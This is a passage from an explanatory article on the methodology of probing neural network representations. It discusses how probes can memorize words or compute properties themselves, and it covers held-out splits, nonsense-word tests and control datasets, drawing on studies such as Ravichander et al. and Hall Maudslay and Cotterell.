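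None of these rules would stop a probe from learning an ending. A past-tense probe trained on "walked" and "jumped" may be right about "climbed" only because it has learned to detect the piece "ed", which requires the network only to preserve its input. Shared pieces may also have helped the random copy of BERT, which still got 48.8 percent of the remaining part-of-speech items right. Ray Choudhury and Kalra averaged the vectors of a word's pieces, and even a random network starts from the same vector each time "ing" occurs. Some of the random copy's correct answers will just be guesses at common tags. Bisazza and Tump avoided the problem of shared pieces because their networks had one vector per whole word and no access to spelling.

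A researcher can check whether a probe relies on the "ed" ending by training it on regular verbs such as "walked" and testing it on irregular verbs such as "sang" and "went". But there are few irregular verbs, and a probe may fail on them even if the vectors mark tense, because "ed" worked so well in training that the probe learned nothing else. Adding words such as "sacred" and "hundred" to the training set would help, because they end in "ed" without being past-tense verbs.

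Words with similar meanings often have similar vectors, so a label that a probe stores for "huge" may carry over to "enormous". A probe that has learned that "April" and "May" are proper nouns will probably be right about "June". It could store one label for months, another for colors and another for parts of the body. With a few hundred such labels, it would do well on new words even if nothing in the vectors marked parts of speech in general.

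The remedy is to hold out whole clusters of words with similar meanings. *Evaluating Interpolation and Extrapolation Performance of Neural Retrieval Models* (2022) describes a procedure for search queries that would also work for words. It sorts the queries into five clusters with *k*-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors. Each model trains on four clusters and is scored separately on new queries from those four and from the fifth. This repeats until every cluster has been held out once. For a probe, the difference between the two scores would show how much it depended on training on close neighbors of the test words.

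The better a network separates parts of speech, the more closely its word clusters will match them. If all the adverbs form one cluster, holding it out removes every adverb from training, so the probe must fail on adverbs because the network separated them well. Clustering each label's words separately and holding out one cluster per label avoids this. Clustering with vectors from another model also helps, because every layer under study then has the same split.

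A strict split can also make the training set too poor to learn from. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023) checks for this in hate-speech detection. The researchers set aside a random tenth of the data before making a difficult split. Models trained on the difficult split did badly on its test set, but on the random tenth they did about as well as models trained on randomly selected data. The training set was therefore adequate, and the difficulty came from the test set. Probing researchers can make the same check by setting aside a random sample of word types, though this leaves less data for training.

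### Classes too small to divide

Nouns and verbs are easy to divide into training and test halves because there are thousands of them, but English has only a few dozen common prepositions. Dividing these at random leaves the probe with a handful of examples to generalize from, and the score can change considerably depending on which half contains "of".

Some classes can't be divided. The Penn Treebank, for example, has a tag that applies only to the word "to". If "to" is in the test half, the probe wasn't trained on that tag and will get every occurrence wrong, whatever the vectors contain. Ray Choudhury and Kalra discarded test items whose label was missing from the training data, which is sensible but means the score no longer covers those labels.

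For prepositions, a researcher can leave out one word at a time. One probe trains without "under" and is tested on "under", another does the same with "between", and so on. This requires a new probe for each word and still doesn't work for "to". It is simpler to hold out only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and to report the small classes separately as words for which the split can't rule out memorization. This is a substantial exception, because the small classes make up a large share of running text.

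### Invented words

An invented word is certain to be new to the probe. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) trained probes on ordinary English sentences, then tested them on sentences in which they had replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with nonsense words. They drew on 1,361 nonsense word types and matched each replacement to the original word's part of speech and grammatical form, so each sentence kept its grammatical structure.

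They used two kinds of probe on BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. One predicts which pairs of words are linked in a sentence's grammatical tree. Its accuracy fell by an average of 15.4 points on nonsense sentences, though on BERT it stayed 20.4 points above a baseline built from fastText vectors and word positions.

The other probe predicts how far apart two words are in the tree, and its score is the correlation between predicted and true distances. One baseline ignores the words and always gives the most common tree for a sentence of that length. The probe's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037 on BERT and from 0.074 to 0.017 on RoBERTa. On GPT-2, the probe scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to its neighbor.

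Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes had relied partly on meaning. For example, a probe might have learned that "dog" and "barks" tend to go together, which doesn't help when both words are nonsense. They do not conclude that the networks lack syntax, and they suggest training probes on nonsense sentences too.

But the networks had probably never encountered these words either, which could also explain the fall. A tokenizer may break an invented word into an unusual series of pieces, and the network may then represent the whole sentence badly. The baselines that ignore the words score the same on both sets of sentences, so the structures did not get harder, but the network may still have handled the nonsense words worse than real ones.

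A third set of test sentences, using real and fairly common words kept out of the probe's training set, would help to separate the two explanations. If accuracy falls when these replace words from that set, the probe is the likely cause, because the network has often seen both. Any further fall on nonsense words would suggest that the network is also a cause. For a fair comparison, the real replacements would have to fit their sentences as badly as the nonsense words do.

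The nonsense sentences also leave a probe some shortcuts. The invented words have regular English endings, and small words such as "the" and "of" are unchanged. A probe could still use "-ed" to find a verb, or follow a memorized pattern of linking "the" to a word on its right. BERT's lead of 20.4 points is good evidence that its probe wasn't relying only on memorized nouns and verbs, but some of that lead may come from these clues.

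### Training on easy examples and testing on hard ones

An extrapolation split holds out a kind of example instead of a set of words. In *Test Harder than You Train*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021) sorted examples into easy and hard, trained a small probe on the easy ones, and tested it on the hard ones. They also trained a probe on all the examples and tested it on the same hard ones, to see how much of any drop in performance came from the test set alone.

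One of Kunz and Kuhlmann's definitions of easy and hard tokens targets memorization in part-of-speech tagging on BERT. A token is easy if it has its word's most common tag and hard otherwise. Depending on the layer, the probe trained on easy tokens scored 23 to 42 points below normal accuracy, and the probe trained on all tokens scored 11 to 35 points below. Both did worst in the early layers, and Kunz and Kuhlmann infer that probes there rely heavily on the form of the word.

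The result for the probe trained on all the data is the more useful of the two. In the easy training set, each word has only one tag, so a probe can make no mistakes in training by storing one tag per word, but doing so lowers its score on the hard set. By Kunz and Kuhlmann's formula, a word missing from the training text also counts as hard, so the hard set mixes unfamiliar words with familiar words in unusual roles. Separate scores for the two groups would be easier to interpret.

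For grammatical relations, they used the distance between a word and its head. A probe trained only on adjacent pairs never scored above 46 percent on pairs more than four words apart. Adding pairs two words apart to the training set raised the best score to 62 percent, and training on all distances raised it to 85 percent. The probe trained on adjacent pairs had evidently learned something that worked mainly at short range. But some relations rarely occur between adjacent words, such as the link between a main verb and the verb of a subordinate clause, so that probe may have seen few examples of their labels.

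Sentence length made much less difference. A probe trained on short sentences and tested on long ones usually had part-of-speech accuracy only a point or two below that of the probe trained on everything. Kunz and Kuhlmann warn that a failure to extrapolate doesn't show that the representation lacks the property, because the probe may have learned to use some other feature.

### When the probe works out the answer itself

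The opposite error is also possible, because a probe can succeed on unseen words even when the network has not computed the property. In the earlier example, a word had the property when its two yes-or-no features disagreed. A probe with a hidden layer that trains on half of the ten thousand words learns to compare the features itself, so it scores 100 percent on the other half even though the network never compares them.

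The letter-counting study may be a real case. Suppose that a token's vector contains its spelling and nothing else, with a 1 for each letter that occurs at each position and a 0 for each letter that doesn't. If *xᵢ* is the entry for *p* at position *i*, the number of *p*'s is

*s* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *xₙ*.

This is a weighted sum with every weight equal to 1, so even a linear probe can calculate it and turn it into an answer with the scoring rule above. The probe would count the *p*'s correctly in every new word, even though the network had never counted anything.

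The study's results fit this explanation. The single-token probes did best in the early layers, where the network has had little opportunity to count but the token's spelling may already be available. *Models In a Spelling Bee* found that language models learn which characters make up their tokens. The study does have separate evidence that the last layers make the correct answer less likely. But the probes only show that the count can be calculated from the vectors, not that the network had already calculated it before those layers.

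## Datasets in which the property carries no signal

Even when a network, rather than the probe, has worked out a property, the network's task may not have required it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested for this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with control datasets, which are versions of the network's training data in which the property can't help with the task, usually because the property has the same value in every example.

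A control task changes only the probe's labels, whereas a control dataset is used to train a new network on data in which the property carries no signal for the task. The researcher then probes that network with the real labels to test whether the property can still be decoded. A probe can decode a property that the network didn't need for its task, even if the probe memorizes nothing.

### Tense and number in pairs of sentences

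Ravichander and colleagues used natural language inference, a task in which the network receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false, or does neither. Their data came from MultiNLI, which has 392,702 training pairs. They studied three properties: the tense of the main verb, the number (singular or plural) of the main clause's subject, and the number of its direct object.

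1. Label every sentence for the property automatically, using a parser.
2. Keep only the pairs in which both sentences have one chosen value. Ravichander and colleagues chose the values that left the most data, which were past tense, singular subjects and singular objects. This gave them 69,652, 102,452 and 43,178 training pairs.
3. Train one network on these pairs and another on an equally large sample of ordinary MultiNLI pairs.
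4. Freeze both networks and train a probe on each to predict the property from a sentence's vector. The probe's sentences have both values in equal numbers, so chance is 50 percent.

The probe had one hidden layer of 200 units, and Ravichander and colleagues used a held-out vocabulary for the words that carry the property.

They tried four kinds of network. The simplest adds up the vectors of a sentence's words. The other three run a recurrent network over the sentence in both directions and take its last state, the average of its states, or the largest value in each position across all states. All four started from GloVe word vectors, which were already trained on unlabeled text. The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent.

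| Network | Tense: ordinary data | Tense: control data | Subject number: ordinary | Subject number: control | Object number: ordinary | Object number: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 74.4 |
| Recurrent, average | 82.9 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| Recurrent, maximum | 81.1 | 81.0 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| Recurrent, last state | 80.4 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 78.9 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

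Every network trained on control data scores more than 20 points above chance. Networks trained on ordinary data score higher in ten of the twelve comparisons, but their average lead over all twelve is only 0.8 points. Ravichander and colleagues report one score per network without a margin of error, so we can't tell whether that lead is real.

The control networks had still learned inference. On test pairs with the same constant property, they were usually more accurate than the ordinary networks, and never more than 0.2 points less accurate.

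### Reading the result for subject number

An ordinary inference dataset might pair the premise "The dogs are asleep" with the hypothesis "Only one dog is asleep". The hypothesis is false because the premise has a plural subject. The singular-subject dataset excludes this pair but could include "The dog is asleep" with "The animal is awake". A network trained on it never has to tell singular subjects from plural ones. The researcher then gives the network new sentences, half of which have plural subjects, and probes the resulting vectors.

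The recurrent network that uses its last state scored 78.9 percent after this training, so its vectors contain something that predicts subject number even though the task never required it. The 81.5 percent from ordinary training is therefore poor evidence that inference on MultiNLI requires subject number.

If the control network had scored about 50 percent and the ordinary network 81.5 percent, the natural explanation would be that the ordinary network learned subject number because it varied and mattered in training. Low scores on both would mean either that the vectors lack the property or that the probe isn't expressive enough to detect it, a possibility Barez and colleagues note about low accuracy in general.

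Two networks can both have a property in their vectors while only one uses it, so the actual result doesn't show that the ordinary network makes no use of subject number. The small difference between the two networks also doesn't show that needing a property has little effect, because nobody knows how many MultiNLI pairs depend on subject number. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that there is no reference data on what a dataset requires. The control network's score is enough to support their main point, that a property can be decodable without being needed.

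### What the networks started with

The GloVe vectors are an obvious source for the property, since they already differ for "dog" and "dogs" in ways that reflect how people use the two words. Ravichander and colleagues therefore trained networks that started from random word vectors. For the network that adds up word vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 83.7 to 60.1 percent. When they repeated the control experiment with random starting vectors, all the probes scored between 61 and 71 percent. Ordinary training gave the higher score in only seven of the twelve comparisons, and its average lead was 0.3 points.

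GloVe thus supplied much of the information but not all of it. The published scores suggest that training on inference gradually removes some of what GloVe supplied. With GloVe vectors, the last-state network scored 81.5 percent on subject number after training on 102,452 ordinary pairs, but 71.8 percent in the experiment on word vectors, which apparently used all of MultiNLI. The ordinary sample therefore has to match the control dataset in size. Otherwise, comparing the control network's 78.9 percent with 71.8 percent would wrongly suggest that a network represents subject number better when subject number is irrelevant to its task.

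Ravichander and colleagues say that networks "learn to encode" properties they don't need, but their comparisons don't include an untrained network. Some of the accuracy above chance could come from random word vectors, for example if the probe recognizes "are" or "were" in sentences with plural subjects.

*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) includes the missing comparison in a study of image classifiers. Each image shows one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colors, and in the main experiment the three features are unrelated. A network trained to classify shape therefore gains nothing from color or texture. Probes could read all three features from untrained networks with accuracy well above chance. Training made the target feature easier to read unless accuracy was already perfect. The other two became harder to read, but accuracy on them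 stayed above chance. The unneeded features were left over from before training, so these networks had not learned them.

Hermann and Lampinen also found that training can make a useful feature harder to decode. When shape and color both predicted the label perfectly, one of their networks favored color, and shape was less decodable at some layers than before training. So a fall in probe accuracy doesn't show that a feature was useless for the task.

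In recent work, probes still score about as well on untrained networks as on trained ones. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that generates drug molecules. The drug-likeness probe scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one, and the scores for every property were within 0.036 of each other. Only the trained network could generate good molecules, so the probes evidently did not detect what it had learned.

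*When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?* (2026) reports gains of less than 0.014 over an untrained network that reads linked database tables. It attributes these small gains to the network's residual design, in which each layer adds to the vector it receives, so input information can remain readable at every later layer. It recommends probing for something absent from the input to the probed position, such as a property of the values in a linked row.

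### A letter inserted at random

Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which they knew exactly what information the network needed. The premise and the hypothesis were strings of the letters *a* and *b*, and the premise entailed the hypothesis if both started with the same letter. For example, "a" entailed "ab" but not "ba". They inserted a *c* at a random place after the first letter in half of the strings. The probe had to detect whether a string contained a *c*, which was irrelevant to the task.

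A recurrent network with 200 units learned the task perfectly from 20,000 pairs. A probe trained on its vectors then detected *c* in new strings with 90.3 percent accuracy, compared with 50.2 percent for always giving the more common answer. Smaller networks did the task just as well, but *c* was harder to detect in their vectors. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a network with less capacity keeps less irrelevant information. Making the probe larger did not reliably raise its accuracy.

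In the "uncorrelated" version, *c* appears only in premises that start with *a*. The letter is unrelated to the correct answer, but it can still help the network because it reveals the premise's first letter, which the network needs. The version with *c* inserted at random is therefore the better test.

They also tried to make the network discard *c* by training it against a second classifier and rewarding it whenever that classifier failed. The second classifier's accuracy fell below that of always guessing the same label. But a new classifier trained afterward detected *c* with at least 94.5 percent accuracy at all six strengths of this training, compared with 90.3 percent without the training. One classifier's failure to find a property is therefore weak evidence that the property is gone.

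### When truth never varies

Researchers can run the same kind of test on small language models because they can train them from scratch on text they control. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sequences of a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". Both attributes are correct in a share ρ of the sequences and random in the rest.

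A model that notices a wrong first attribute can expect a random second one. If there are many possible attributes, knowing whether the sequence is true saves on average

*H*₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when predicting the second attribute. The saving is about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99, 0.01 bits at ρ = 0.999, and nothing at ρ = 1. The last case is in effect a control dataset, though Ravfogel and colleagues don't call it one, because truth is constant.

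Linear probes were trained on equal numbers of true and false sequences. At ρ = 0.99, a one-layer model memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches of training, and the probe could separate true from false after about 7,500. The separation appeared later at ρ = 0.999 and never appeared at ρ = 1. Unlike in the inference experiments, the property was absent when the training task did not require it.

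However, the outcome depended on the model's design. In a simplified model that gave fixed, equal weight to every earlier token, true and false sequences did become separable at ρ = 1. When Ravfogel and colleagues let the model learn these weights, it soon attended only to the current token, so information about the first pair no longer reached the vector for the second subject. A network's ability to discard an unneeded property can therefore affect whether that property stays decodable.

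### Useless squares in Othello

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) compared needed and unneeded features within a single dataset. They trained a transformer to predict legal moves in randomly generated games of Othello. At any point in a game, only some squares affect which moves are legal next. Linear probes decoded these squares better than the irrelevant ones at every layer, and the gap tended to grow with depth. The probes still decoded the irrelevant squares better than chance.

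Rofin and colleagues explain this by separating the training signal into three parts. The direct part comes from predicting the next move, and its influence on irrelevant squares was indistinguishable from zero. The second part comes from predicting later moves, since a square that doesn't matter now may matter soon, and later positions can use the current vector. The third part arises because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a calculation learned where it is useful also runs where it isn't. Both of these indirect parts had a positive influence on irrelevant squares. In two simpler tasks, training without the indirect parts made the currently useless feature much harder to probe.

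*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) uses a looser control, in which the training tasks leave out some properties. It trained small models to predict between 1 and 16 properties of permutations (reorderings of a list). Linear probes for the omitted properties reached an average *R*² of 0.21 in models trained on one property and 0.31 in models trained on eight. The models' answers about such properties were right at most 17 percent of the time, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 33 percent. A probe could thus extract information that the models could not turn into answers. This control is weaker than making the property constant, because an omitted property may be related to one that the model did learn.

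### Was subject number really useless?

The third part of the signal that Rofin and colleagues describe suggests a problem with the singular-subject dataset. The dataset fixes the number of the main clause's subject, but other nouns can still be singular or plural, and their number can determine a pair's label. For example, "She fed the dogs" contradicts "She fed only one dog". Noun number is therefore useful for the task, even though subject number is not. A network that learns to distinguish "dog" from "dogs" as an object will probably also distinguish them as subjects, because it processes both with the same weights.

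The filter was also imperfect. Ravichander and colleagues' labeling rules matched the existing subject-number labels in the probing data only 87.8 percent of the time, so some plural subjects must have remained in the control dataset. Even a small leak can matter if it helps with the task. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment, one random sequence in a thousand was enough to make truth decodable.

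Filtering also changes other features of the dataset. The singular-object dataset keeps only 11 percent of MultiNLI's training pairs. In the corresponding test pairs, the most common answer makes up 39.5 percent, compared with 36.5 percent in the full test set. Past-tense pairs probably come more often from stories, with different vocabulary and longer sentences. An ordinary sample of the same size doesn't correct for these differences. A fairer comparison would match the two datasets on sentence length, source and answers as well as size.

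The probe could also have relied on something other than subject number. The network that adds up word vectors has no information about word order, so it can't represent which noun is the subject. The probe still scored 75.7 percent on this network after control training, presumably by using words that tend to accompany plural subjects. Using the same probe on both networks makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show what information the probe used to reach either score.

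### A version for single words

Control datasets suit properties of whole sentences, for which control tasks are hard to define. Belinkov remarks that the idea also works for properties of words but doesn't describe a design. Making the property constant is awkward for words. If every noun in the training text is singular, "dogs" never appears, and the probe then has to use a vector that training hasn't updated.

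It is better to keep both values and make the difference irrelevant. English verbs allow this, because most of them show the subject's number in the present tense but not in the past:

1. Write simple sentences such as "the dog barks" and choose the number of each noun at random.
2. Make a second copy of the text in the past tense, with the same nouns. "The dog barked" and "the dogs barked" have the same verb, so the noun's number no longer helps to predict it. Leave out "was" and "were".
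3. Train one small language model from scratch on each copy, with a single token for each whole word, so that the plural ending isn't visible.
4. Probe both models, and an untrained one, for the number of nouns that the probe hasn't seen.

If the probe does better on the present-tense model than on the past-tense one, this is probably because predicting present-tense verbs required the noun's number. If it does equally well on both, that requirement made no measurable difference.

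Bisazza and Tump similarly removed gender marking from their Italian data, which made gender much harder to probe. This differs from the result for inference, perhaps because translation into Italian constantly requires gender, while few inference pairs depend on tense or number.

### Models too large to retrain

Each control dataset requires training a new network, which is practical for a small model but not for a large pretrained one. According to Rofin and colleagues, this is why most interpretability research on large language models studies only the finished model. For a large model, the researcher would also have to alter an enormous body of text so that the property was no longer useful.

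Fine-tuning a pretrained model on a control dataset takes much less compute, but the model, like the GloVe vectors, has probably already learned the property during pretraining. Comparing it with a copy fine-tuned on ordinary data can show whether the new task strengthens or preserves the property, but not why the property was there in the first place.

Researchers can instead test whether a trained model uses the property. Belinkov describes a method in which researchers train a linear probe, remove the information it used from the vectors, and repeat this with new probes. They then measure how much worse the model does at its own task. High probe accuracy for a property did not always mean that removing it made the model much worse.

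*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a model's activations down into features and compares the features a probe weights most with those that most affect the model's true-or-false answers. The two sets overlapped only weakly. Removing the shared features changed the model's answers considerably more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe used. Removing the probe-only features mainly changed the probe's output.
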